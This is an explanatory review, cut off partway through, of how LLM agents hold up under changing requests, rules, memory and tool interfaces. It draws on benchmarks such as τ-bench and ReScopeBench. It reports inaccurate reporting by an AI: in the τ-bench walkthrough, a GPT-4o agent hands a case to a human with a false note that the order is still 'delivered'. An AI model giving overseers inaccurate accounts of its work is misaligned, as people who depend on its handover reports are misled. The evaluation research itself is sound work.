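# Robustness of learned agents to drift, multiple users and realistic tools, and the limits of simulated tests

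## Learned agents, simulated tests and the kinds of change

A learned agent is a trained model together with the software that lets it call tools, keep notes and act over many steps on people's behalf. In most current agents, the model is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use such agents to answer customers, change bookings and edit code. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps doing its job when conditions change, such as when customers start asking for different things, the company rewrites its rules, a tool fails or is renamed, or several people give the agent instructions at once.

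Developers measure much of this in simulation before release. They build a simulated shop or airline, have another model play the customer, and count how many of several dozen or several hundred tasks the agent completes. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but it is much less clear how far their results apply to a service that runs for years, for a great many people, with tools that other companies keep changing.

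### One request, step by step

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes messages to the model, runs the tool calls that the model writes, and stores its notes. The environment consists of the databases, files and applications the agent acts on, and the rules that govern them. The model's only information about each tool is the tool interface, which consists of the tool's name, description and list of parameters.

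In a survey of the field, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a single tool call as

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

where d is the tool, u the arguments that the model supplies, s the state of the environment before the call, s′ the state after it, and f the feedback that comes back (a record, some text, an error code). The harness adds f to the history of the conversation. The model reads the history and writes its next action, which may be another call, a message to the customer or a closing answer, and so the loop goes on. The model never reads s′ itself. It has only the feedback, and it must infer or look up whatever the feedback leaves out.

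*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), released in June 2024, is a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The conference version (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a whole conversation between a simulated customer, Yusuf Rossi, and an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rossi has received five items in one order and wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home.

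1. The harness gives the model the shop's written policy, the tool interfaces and Rossi's first message. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer, so the model asks for an email address. Rossi would rather not share it and offers his name and postcode.
2. The model writes a call to a look-up tool with the name and postcode as arguments. The harness runs the function and adds the result, a customer number, to the history.
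3. Two more calls fetch the order, whose status is "delivered", and the range of keyboards. The clicky one with coloured lighting is out of stock. Rossi settles for one with no backlight.
4. Rossi confirms, and the model writes a call to the exchange tool that lists the keyboard alone. The function checks the order's status, the stock and the payment method, works out a refund of $3.17, and writes to the database. The order's status is now "exchange requested".
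5. Rossi brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, gets his consent and calls the same tool again. The tool returns an error, because it accepts only orders with the status "delivered".
6. The agent hands the case to a human colleague, with a note that the status is still "delivered". That is false.

Both calls had the right form and the first one worked, but the policy allowed only one exchange per order and told the agent to collect all the items before making the call. The model had access to the policy throughout, and the feedback from the first exchange contained the new status. Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 of this agent's failures in the shop by hand and attributed a quarter to wrong decisions of this sort. More than half came from wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer.

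The tools in this example are Python functions that come with the test. In deployment, many tools belong to somebody else, and agents often reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. A server publishes a list of its tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The harness fetches the list, gives it to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate connection for every tool, but whoever runs the server can reword a description or rename a parameter without changing the agent, and perhaps without telling the server's users.

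### How τ-bench scores an agent

*τ-bench* has two settings, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. For each task, an LLM (GPT-4 in the original) plays the customer from a hidden instruction describing who the customer is, what they want and how they behave. The agent has tools and a written policy but cannot see the instruction, and the simulated user cannot see the agent's tool calls. The two exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation or the agent has used up 30 actions.

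Then a program compares the final database with the correct one. This works only if each task has exactly one correct final database, and Yao and colleagues spent most of their effort trying to ensure this. They rewrote each instruction until the customer's wishes and the policy together allowed only one outcome, and they ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities, though some faulty tasks remained. If the customer also wants to know something, the program searches the agent's messages for the answer. For example, one customer returns a water bottle and asks how much money each of two options would save, and the agent passes only if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

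The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction in its engineering guidance on evaluations. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome means that an agent gets no credit for fluent wording alone. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss policy violations. An agent that sends back the water bottle without asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy but still scores 1.

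In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 edition from Sierra, the company behind the series, reports about 85% for text agents with a reasoning step. It also adds a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. The best model completed about 25% of the bank tasks, or 40% when the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed.

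### Performance and the robustness gap

So "how good is this agent?" has no answer until someone says at what. Define an agent's performance, J, as its expected score over a distribution of tasks, users, tools and times. The test has one such distribution and actual use has another. The robustness gap is the difference:

robustness gap = J(test) − J(use)

When scores are either 0 or 1, J is the success rate. A small gap does not prove that an agent is good, since an agent that fails at everything has a gap of zero. Nobody can compute J(use) before release, because part of the distribution lies in the future.

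In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. They run all tasks under normal conditions, run them again with a disturbance, and divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. The disturbances are tool faults, altered tool interfaces and reworded requests. The ratio makes strong and weak agents easier to compare, but it does not show the absolute loss. A fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 10% to 9% both give 0.9.

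### What can change between test and use

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Drift is distribution shift that arises over time while the agent is deployed. It helps to classify changes by what they alter, because different kinds have different remedies.

Suppose the shop starts selling to businesses, and bulk orders, once rare, become common. The mix of requests has changed, but the right response to each one is still the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

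Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The agent should now refuse a refund to a customer who writes on day 20, although last year a customer who sent the same message got one. The correct response to the same request has changed, which statisticians call concept shift. An experiment in the *τ-bench* paper suggests that a test can easily miss this change. Yao and colleagues ran the GPT-4o agent without the written policy. Its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline, which has intricate baggage and refund rules, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop. Most of its successes in the shop therefore seem to have come from common sense about how shops work, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent would obey a new rule that goes against common sense.

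Finally, the tools or the environment's dynamics may change while the customers and the rules stay the same. The dynamics are what happens after an action. For example, exchanges that used to take effect at once may now wait for overnight approval, or a payment service may have begun to time out. If engineers change only how a tool looks to the model, such as its name, without changing what it does, the change is interface drift. The dynamics also include who can use which tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a telephone-support setting in which the customer has their own tools, such as the switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Success dropped by around 20% compared with runs in which the agent had every tool itself.

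A formula makes the difference plain. Sort requests into types, let w(r) be the share of requests of type r, and let s(r) be the agent's success rate on that type. Then

J = Σ w(r) · s(r)

The weights w change when the mix of requests changes, but a change in the rules or tools affects the success rates s, so the agent can do worse on requests it used to handle perfectly.

Take some invented figures. An agent succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones. In the test, 90% of requests are routine:

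0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%

A year later the simple questions have moved to a help page and only 70% of what reaches the agent is routine:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%

The overall success rate has dropped by seven points, even though the agent and its success rate on each type of request have not changed. An operator who watches only the overall rate might well look for a fault in the model.

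Anyone who knows the new mix of requests can correct for this gap by reweighting the old test results, which gives 84.5% without running any new tasks. This works only if the test contained both types of request. A test of routine requests alone gives 95% and provides no estimate of the success rate on unusual ones. A test with very few unusual requests gives only an imprecise estimate. In a set of 50 tasks, the size of the *τ-bench* airline set, a 90/10 mix includes five unusual requests, and a success rate of 60% measured on five tasks has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. At a weight of 30%, that contributes nearly seven points of uncertainty to the corrected figure, about as much as the drop itself. Reweighting also assumes that the unusual requests in the test resemble those that arise in use, and it does not account for new rules or new tools.

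### Why the average conceals unreliability

Even when nothing changes, an agent's average success rate can mislead, because it does not show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time or on any task now and then. For this reason Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent's chance of success on a given task is p, that task contributes p to the power k. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run the results and keep whichever one works, but not a customer with a cancelled flight, who gets one attempt.

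Suppose two hypothetical agents both average 80%. The first always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half, so its pass^8 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6⁸, or about 51%. The second has an 80% chance of succeeding on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. An operator could give the first agent only the tasks it always gets right and send the rest to people. The operator couldn't divide the second agent's work this way, because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

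The 2024 GPT-4o agent averaged 61.2% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so their difficulty must have varied a good deal. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the tasks were ones it would complete every time.

An evaluator can estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and computing C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate is 28/45, or 62%, for pass^2 and 1/45, or 2%, for pass^8. The formula requires at least k runs per task, so ten runs can't be used to directly estimate how often an agent would succeed a thousand times in a row.

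*τ-bench* uses the same database and customer instruction in every attempt at a task. Yao and colleagues also set the agent's model to its least random setting but let the simulated user's model vary, so most of the variation between attempts presumably came from what the simulated customer said. A high pass^8 therefore means that the agent can handle eight versions of one conversation in a shop where nothing else changes.

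Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and then average over tasks. The result for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The two invented agents score 0.52 and 0.36. On the leaderboard for Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent completes 73.8% of the tasks with a consistency of 0.46, and another completes 59.2% with a consistency of 0.65. The least successful agent completes 32.1% and has a consistency of 0.69. An agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent, so the consistency score is of little use without the success rate.

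### What a bounded simulation fixes in advance

*τ-bench* is a bounded simulation, meaning a test with a fixed, finite set of tasks, users, tools and time, usually reset between runs. These bounds let laboratories compare their agents under the same conditions and keep costs low, at about 61 cents per task in the original shop test. However, each bound also removes something that varies when agents are used in practice.

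- The tasks are fixed. There are 165 in the original, each with a single correct outcome. A request that the designers did not think of, or one to which two reasonable employees would respond differently, has no place in the set.
- The users are fixed, as is the model that plays them. That choice alone can move the result: Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent the same, changed only the model behind the simulated user, and got success rates from 67.0% to 75.9%. The shop's policy also limits the agent to one customer per conversation, so two people never give it conflicting instructions.
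- The tools are fixed. The shop has 15 and the airline 13, all of them deterministic functions, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. They do not time out, and nobody renames them halfway through.
- The duration is fixed, at 30 actions or fewer. The airline's calendar stands still as well: its policy gives the time as three in the afternoon on 15 May 2024, in every run.
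- The starting point is fixed by a reset. Every attempt at a task begins with the same database and an empty history. In *τ²-bench*, Barres and colleagues attach to each task a set of functions that put the fault in place, for instance by switching on airplane mode, before the conversation starts. A reset keeps one run from contaminating the next. It also rules out any test of an agent that works from notes it made last month, under rules that have since changed.

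## Changes in the environment and outdated experience

The resets in *τ-bench* prevent an agent from learning its job over time, which is one of the main reasons to keep an agent in the same job for months. An agent that stays in a job can find out where a company keeps its files and which approvals a refund needs, and write that down. Saved experience means the notes, facts and procedures that an agent stores from earlier tasks. It spares the agent from working everything out again, as long as the environment has not changed since the agent stored it.

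Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes saved experience as a loop of writing, managing and reading. At step t the agent receives an input x and chooses an action a:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M is the store of saved experience, R the function that picks out the entries relevant to the input, g the current goals, and π the model. The agent then updates the store:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

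where o is the feedback from the environment and r any reward. The function U does more than append. It may summarise, merge or delete entries. Because the store shapes the next action and the action shapes the next entry, one wrong entry can spoil many later tasks. Du warns that outdated recall can be worse than no recall. An agent with no note has to look things up, while an agent with an outdated note has a reason not to.

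Whether to trust a note is partly a matter of cost. Let q be the chance that the note is outdated, c the cost of checking it, and f the cost of a failed attempt. Checking first always costs c. Acting on the note costs nothing extra if it is right, and f + c if it is wrong, since the agent then has to look the fact up anyway. Trusting the note is cheaper on average when

q < c / (f + c)

In one simulated medical-records system, described below, a look-up costs 5 units and a write costs 2. Trusting a note then has the lower expected cost unless the chance that it is outdated exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. But this assumes that a wrong action fails visibly and does no harm. If the shop that shortened its return period has a refund tool that doesn't check dates, an agent with the old rule in its notes will keep granting late refunds, and no error or other feedback will show that the note is outdated.

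### A delivery folder moves

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark *ReScopeBench* and follows one outdated note through it. The agent receives a stream of 16 tasks in a simulated file system. In each task, it has to create index files for four requested file lists and put every index in the correct delivery folder. The agent in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

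1. After the fourth task, the agent's notes contain an entry for a list called Riverlight Ledger. It gives the identifiers of the workspace and the list, the delivery lane (amber), the identifier of the folder behind that lane, a routing code, and a setting that forbids overwriting.
2. Just before the seventh task, the benchmark replaces the folder behind the amber lane with a new one. The delivery rules stay the same, and no message mentions the change.
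3. In the seventh task, the agent calls the delivery tool with the details from its notes. The tool returns an error which states that the request does not satisfy the current delivery policy. The agent has one unit of its reading budget left. It adds a warning to its notes that the entry is outdated and that it should refresh the policy and the lane before trying again.
4. In the ninth task, the agent lists the delivery lanes and finds the new folder identifier. It also looks up the policy, which has not changed. It rewrites the entry with the new identifier, keeps the other five details, and delivers the index.
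5. In tasks 11 to 14 and again in task 16, it delivers the same list straight from its notes, without looking anything up.

The error message was misleading because it indicated a problem with the policy when only the folder had changed. An agent that took the message literally might have discarded good rules and kept using the old folder location.

The agent would have earned the same score for this delivery in the ninth task even if it had updated its notes badly. It could have delivered to the new folder but left the old identifier in its notes, where it could cause another failure in task 11. It could also have rewritten the whole entry and lost the overwriting setting. Selective revision means correcting what has become false while keeping what is still true, so evaluators can only measure it by checking the notes as well as scoring the tasks.

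### How ReScopeBench is built

*ReScopeBench* has 18 simulated environments, including cinema booking, medical appointments, cloud computing and a delivery robot. Huang and colleagues first chose facts and rules that an agent could discover with its tools. They then wrote tasks that repeatedly use those facts and rules, and designed changes that make some of them false and leave others true. The benchmark has 352 tasks, arranged in streams of 16, 24 or 32, and 26 unannounced changes. Each stream has one to three changes, and the first comes between the fifth and thirteenth tasks.

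Eleven of the changes alter rules. Four alter locations or identifiers, as in the folder case, and four alter what is available, for example by cancelling train services and opening replacements. Three change who has permission to do something, two change which tools complete an operation, and the last two combine types.

Each of 20 models went through every stream twice. Both runs had the same starting state, tasks, tools, budgets and changes, and every task began with a fresh conversation. In one run, the model kept its notes, its written procedures and a searchable history of earlier tasks. In the other, the harness erased all three after each task. The difference between the two scores estimates the effect of the saved experience on performance.

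That difference depends heavily on the budgets. Many tool calls use up budget units, and the limits allow an agent to finish its tasks and recheck a few things but not to rediscover everything each time. An agent that starts from nothing is therefore bound to do badly. With looser budgets, experience would presumably help less.

Programs score each task from 0 to 100 by checking what the agent delivered. Huang and colleagues average the scores over all tasks, once without experience and once with it. They also average the scores with experience over only the first task that each change affects. To evaluate the notes, they keep a hidden list of claims that are true of the environment at each point and use a judge model to identify which of these claims the notes contain. They calculate coverage, the share of listed claims found in the notes, separately for structure (where things are and how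 they connect) and for rules.

Two further measures concern the period after a change. Update coverage is the share of the new or altered claims that the notes contain after the first affected task. Recovery timeliness also takes account of what the agent should have kept. Let L be the number of tasks from the change until the next change or the end of the stream. Let m be the first of these tasks after which the notes contain all the updated claims together with every still-valid claim that they contained before. Then

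recovery timeliness = 100 × (L − m + 1) / L

and the score is 0 if the notes never reach that point. In the folder case L is 10, because tasks 7 to 16 follow the change, and the corrected entry appeared after the third of them. If the folder had been the only claim at stake, update coverage would have been 0 and recovery timeliness 80.

### Scores before and after a change

The table shows five of the 20 models, chosen to span the range of results.

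| Model | Without experience | With experience | First task after a change | Needed updates recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.86 | 81.12 | 50.37 | 37.63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.86 | 77.50 | 42.11 | 29.37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.94 | 74.98 | 46.75 | 33.27% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.07 | 62.48 | 38.21 | 29.05% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 14.96 | 12.38 | 12.91% |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score with experience, three times its score without it. On the first task after a change, it scored about 31 points below its average. Its notes at that point contained just over a third of the needed updates, and no other model recorded more.

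Even so, all 20 models scored higher on the first task after a change than they averaged without experience. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that partly outdated notes are usually better than none when a change is local, as all 26 of these changes were. Du's warning applies better to individual facts than to a whole store of notes.

Starting to recover quickly is different from recovering fully. GPT-6 Astra ranked second in recovery timeliness but tenth in update coverage, so it missed many updates in its notes at first and added them over the following tasks.

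How far agents recovered also depended on the kind of change. Huang and colleagues measured the advantage of having experience (the score with it minus the score without) from the task before each change to the fourth task affected. Changes of location or identifier initially cut the advantage by 35.98 points, and changes in which tools do the job cut it by 36.63. By the fourth affected task, the advantage was only 0.16 points below its original level after changes of location or identifier, but still 8.69 points below it after changes in tools.

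The tools still worked in these cases, unlike the renamed and failing tools in the next section. In a simulated course-registration system, for instance, some registrations that used to go through one route now required the agent to queue the student and then promote them. Perhaps a new sequence of steps is harder to record than a new identifier. But the location group has only four changes and the tool-path group only two, in different environments with different tasks, so the comparison is only a lead to follow up.

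The scores have other weaknesses. Each model went through each stream only once per condition, and its output was partly random, so it is unknown how much a second run would differ. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, though the large gap between having experience and not having it appears across nearly all of them. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, judged the notes. Huang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge all the notes again, and the two agreed on about 99% of claims. But Sol is also an OpenAI model, was also under test, and used the same scoring rules, so the agreement shows that the judgments are consistent but doesn't establish that they are correct. The task scores do not depend on either judge.

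The environments are also easier than real ones in some respects. Changes happen only between tasks. The designers confirmed in advance that the tools could reveal every change and that an agent could correct its notes within the budget, which is not guaranteed when, for example, a company reorganises its file server.

### Noticing a change and recording it

Update coverage can be low because an agent never knew the old fact, didn't notice that it changed, or noticed but didn't write the change down. Huang and colleagues ruled out the first cause by selecting 487 cases, each a combination of a model, a change and a group of related facts. In every case, the notes had correctly contained all the facts that were about to change and at least one related fact that would stay the same.

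| Task after the change | Replacement content recorded | Still-valid content retained |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21.47% | 89.05% |
| Second | 43.07% | 88.07% |
| Third | 59.40% | 90.38% |
| Fourth | 64.63% | 91.07% |

So agents rarely destroyed good notes while repairing bad ones. More often, they left bad notes in place, and after four tasks about a third of the replacement content was still missing.

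In the file system, the benchmark's logs show when an agent's look-up returned the new folder identifier. After the first affected task, the agent had not yet made a look-up that returned the new identifier in 101 of the 122 combinations of a model and a changed fact. In only eight had it seen the identifier and failed to record it. By the fourth task, it had seen the identifier in all but four. Most of the early shortfall in this environment therefore came from agents not looking up the new identifier.

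The later shortfall came from the notes themselves. Of the 118 combinations in which the agent had seen the new value by the fourth task, 26 had no correct entry at that point. In 12 of these the agent had never made one, and in the other 14 it had made one and then lost it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max recorded a set of new identifiers in one task and dropped them two tasks later. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also from Alibaba, wrote the new identifiers in its notes but left the old ones in a saved procedure, so the two conflicted. Across all environments, about 10% of the completed updates that could be followed for two more tasks became incomplete again within those two tasks.

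Correct notes help agents fulfill requests. Huang and colleagues compared requests within the same tasks in the file system and the medical-records system. Agents fulfilled 95.31% of requests when their notes had all the necessary content, and 71.28% when they didn't. Most of the gap came from requests that the agents never submitted.

In one task in the medical-records system, an agent failed even though its notes contained everything it needed. The task was to make four corrections to patient forms with a budget of 17 units. Each correction used 2 units and each look-up used 5, so the budget covered all four corrections and one look-up. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and made all four corrections with 8 units. GPT-5.4 used 15 units on three look-ups, which left enough for only one correction.

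GPT-5.4 was cautious because its notes included a warning that one of the four records had earlier turned out to be inactive, and advice not to assume that saved identifiers stay active. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had a similar warning. It looked up only that record, found it usable, and completed all four corrections for 13 units. GPT-5.4 also looked up two other records, and because of those extra look-ups it did not complete three of the four corrections.

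### When the new fact is already in view

In *ReScopeBench*, an agent has to discover that something has changed. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that sounds easier, in which the conversation states the change outright but the agent still uses the old value. The paper calls this failure "state drift", a term for the agent's mistake rather than for drift in the environment.

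To check that the mistake is more than a failure to find the right passage, they used a version of *LongMemEval*, a set of questions about long chat histories, in which the prompt always contains the evidence needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and judges from two model families both attributed 16 of the 36 errors (44%) to state drift. With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Human annotators found somewhat less state drift than the judges did, so 44% is best taken as an upper estimate.

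The *StateMemBench* test has 234 long conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance. A program generates the sequence of decisions, revisions and exceptions behind each conversation and replays it to calculate the correct final answer. The program also calculates the answer that a careless reader would give, so an evaluator can tell an outdated answer from one that is simply wrong. In some conversations, a number changes after a decision has been based on it. For example, a project needs five outside annotators because of the size of its team, and the team later shrinks. The old figure of five still appears plainly in the history, and nobody has withdrawn it. Other conversations include a decision that should still hold after later discussion, to test whether systems discard too much.

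*StateMem*, the memory method that Fan and colleagues propose, stores each fact or decision as a separate unit with links to the units it depends on. When a new message contradicts a unit, the model marks that unit as replaced, and an ordinary program follows the links and flags for rechecking every unit that depended on it. When answering a question, the model receives only the current units and the flags. In the folder case, a store like this would hold the folder and the delivery rules as two units, so replacing one would not change the other.

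On *StateMemBench* with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *StateMem* achieved a 36.3% share of correct current answers, against 20.5% for the best alternative. With the small model Qwen-3.5-9B it reached 23.3%, against 14.9% for the best other memory system. These are large relative gains, but they come from single runs, and most answers were still wrong. The conversations also state every dependency explicitly ("since we have this many annotators, we need that many more"). In real work an agent would often have to infer such links, and *StateMem* can only follow links that the model has recorded.

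*EvoArena*, by Jundong Xu and colleagues (2026), extends the question to tool use, with command-line procedures, codebases and user preferences that change over time. According to Huang and colleagues, its changes are unannounced and can follow one another, as in *ReScopeBench*, but it does not score what an agent corrects separately from what it keeps. *AgingBench*, which concerns the slow build-up of stale notes, does not score them separately either.

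### Retaining or adapting when the model itself learns

All these agents learn by writing text, without changing the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A developer can also retrain the model on recent experience. The best-known danger of retraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on old ones. Much research on continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks, has tried to prevent this.

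Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question whether preventing forgetting should always be the goal. They compare two extreme learners that get the same number of training updates. The retaining learner trains on a mixture of all the data it has seen. The restarting learner returns to its initial weights at every change and trains only on current data. Each learner's score is its average error while it is learning and working, so a slow start counts against it.

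Restarting costs a lot at the beginning of each task, because the learner knows nothing. Retaining has a cost that never goes away if old and new data conflict, because the learner settles on a compromise between them. Let D be the total extra error that the restarting learner builds up while it catches up, beyond what the retaining learner builds up while it adjusts. Let I be the retaining learner's permanent disadvantage per step, and let N be the length of the task in steps. Then

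average advantage of retaining = D / N − I

If I is positive, retaining old data helps only on tasks shorter than the critical duration, N = D / I. With invented figures of D = 240 and I = 0.04, the critical duration is 6,000 steps. Retaining is ahead by 0.04 per step on a 3,000-step task and behind by 0.02 per step on a 12,000-step task. If old and new data don't conflict, I is zero or negative, and retaining never becomes a handicap.

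The experiments fit this account. One used photographs from 2004 to 2014 in ten categories whose appearance changes slowly. The retaining learner classified 68.1% correctly on average, and the restarting learner 46.5%. When Lanzillotta and colleagues made each task four times as long, the retaining learner's advantage shrank, to 73.2% against 64.1%. On a sequence of five unrelated image collections, the retaining learner already did worse than the restarting learner, at 43.0% against 47.0%, and on ten simulated robot-arm tasks it did much worse.

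The second axis is the size of the drift. Lanzillotta and colleagues simulated an environment in which the best solution drifts at random, and mapped whether a retaining or restarting learner does better for each combination of task duration and drift size. Retaining is better for a smaller range of combinations as the number of past tasks grows. In the limit of many tasks, the critical duration does not depend on the size of the drift. Larger drift makes old data more misleading, but it also moves the solution further from where the restarting learner begins, so the disadvantages of both approaches grow together.

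How much past data a learner should keep depends on how the environment changes. If the environment varies within fixed bounds, as with seasonal demand, keeping all past data is best in the long run. If it moves steadily in one direction, the learner should use only current data. If it wanders randomly, the learner should use a window of recent tasks, and the best length depends on how long each task lasts. In the simulation, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when tasks lasted ten steps, and only the current task when they lasted a thousand steps.

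The mathematics covers simple error functions, and the experiments used image classifiers and robot controllers, so the numbers do not apply to agents built on language models. Both extreme learners also use or ignore each past task as a whole. In the folder case, the agent learned the delivery rules and the folder identifier in the same task, but the rules called for a long memory and the identifier for a short one.

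### Notes and training compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on sequences of tasks. Some methods rewrite the instructions or keep a written playbook, and others retrain all the weights. In the experiment closest to selective revision, the researchers collected facts that had changed on Wikipedia between monthly snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. They gave each method the changed facts and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. They scored answers with F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct text on a scale from 0 to 1.

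- GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best, learned the most changed facts. It reached 0.24 in the last stage, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The scoring used only changed facts, so the method had no incentive to protect the others.
- Self-distillation trains the model on new data while holding it close to its own earlier answers. It should therefore be cautious, but its score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it struggled to learn the new ones.
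- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. It scored on average 1.6 points (hundredths of F1) above the untrained model, and it was the only method of retraining all the weights that did not trade one kind of fact against the other.

The methods ranked differently when the researchers trained the model, year by year, to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The signal in such reports is weak and noisy. Self-distillation did well, with about 62% accuracy on later years by the end, while GRPO got worse because it often reinforced answers that had been right by luck. Retaining earlier behaviour helps when each new example is mostly noise, but it gets in the way when a fact has changed. An agent in use meets both situations and often cannot distinguish them. All these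 results come from one small model without a reasoning step, and even the best score on changed facts was low.

A last experiment used chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook raised the success of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on examples from a stronger agent raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 40.0%. These results don't show which approach is better, because the two models differ in size and learned from different material. In both cases success fell steeply as the chains got longer, and the trained model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

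Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, retrained agents after changes to real software. These agents work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. Moving them to another version of the LibreOffice office suite, to Windows or to a lower screen resolution cut their success by up to 51%. The retraining needs no human examples, because the agent explores the changed program, a second model generates practice tasks that get harder as the agent improves, and a third evaluates the results.

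Three rounds of this raised success in the changed spreadsheet program by up to 145%. Both percentages are relative to a low base. The two models completed only 6.5% and 15.3% of the spreadsheet tasks before any change, and a 145% gain would raise a 4% success rate, for example, to just under 10%.

Xue and colleagues found little forgetting when they trained one model on five programs in turn. The model completed 19.7% of the spreadsheet tasks right after training on them, and 18.7% after training on two more programs. About 80% of its weights hardly changed during training, which may be part of the reason.

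Retraining takes far more practice than correcting a note. Each round of retraining used 256 generated tasks, or 768 over three rounds, whereas GPT-5.5 corrected its folder entry after one failed delivery and a fresh look-up two tasks later. But a new screen layout is much harder to learn than a new identifier, and would be hard to describe in a note.

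## Changed and failing tool interfaces

The agents in the last section had to correct their notes while their tools kept working, but tools change too. Companies rename parameters, rewrite descriptions and add tools that resemble existing ones, and their services sometimes time out or return wrong values. Such changes can cause errors even in an agent with no saved experience, because a model also learns habits of calling tools during training.

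### One call and four changes

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated map service with 12 tools that look up places in Beijing. They replaced the place names with random letters so that a model could not answer from memory. In one task, a user asks for the coordinates of a place called "tyxbwszy". The agent calls `search_map_coordinates` with the parameter `name` set to "tyxbwszy". The tool returns longitude 116.350646 and latitude 40.222574, which the agent gives to the user.

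A tool's description can change while its name stays the same. In one version of the test, `search_map_coordinates` was redescribed as only a connection test that returns fixed coordinates for the Eiffel Tower, and another tool had taken over the real look-up. No error appeared when an agent called the old tool anyway, received a different pair of coordinates, and reported them as the location of "tyxbwszy".

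If the parameter `name` instead becomes `place_name`, an agent that still writes `name` leaves out a required parameter, and the call fails immediately. The service might also add a similar tool that returns the centre of the district containing a place. An agent that picks this tool makes a valid call but gives the user the wrong coordinates.

Finally, the agent may call the tool correctly and still get a bad result. An error message shows that something went wrong, and an empty result suggests it. But if the tool returns the coordinates of the wrong place in Beijing, the agent can't detect the fault unless it checks the answer another way.

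A validator is a program that checks a call against the current tool interface before the harness runs it. It catches unknown tool names, missing parameters and values of the wrong type, so it would stop the call with the old parameter name. It would let through the calls to the Eiffel Tower tool and the district tool, which are valid but wrong. Because it checks only calls, it also can't detect false results.

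### Interface drift and repair

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested changes that leave a tool's function alone. They treat an interface as a description, a list of parameters and a set of tools on offer, and they write drift as three operators that act one after another:

Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d

The operator δ_d edits only the description, for instance by adding an example that uses an old parameter name. δ_s renames or reorders the parameters, and δ_c adds distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with the correct tool's description.

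The test used 300 examples from *DICE-BENCH*, where the model must work out a tool call from a conversation among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which has single requests for many kinds of tools. The *DICE-BENCH* examples got mild changes and one distractor, while the BFCL examples got stronger changes and three distractors.

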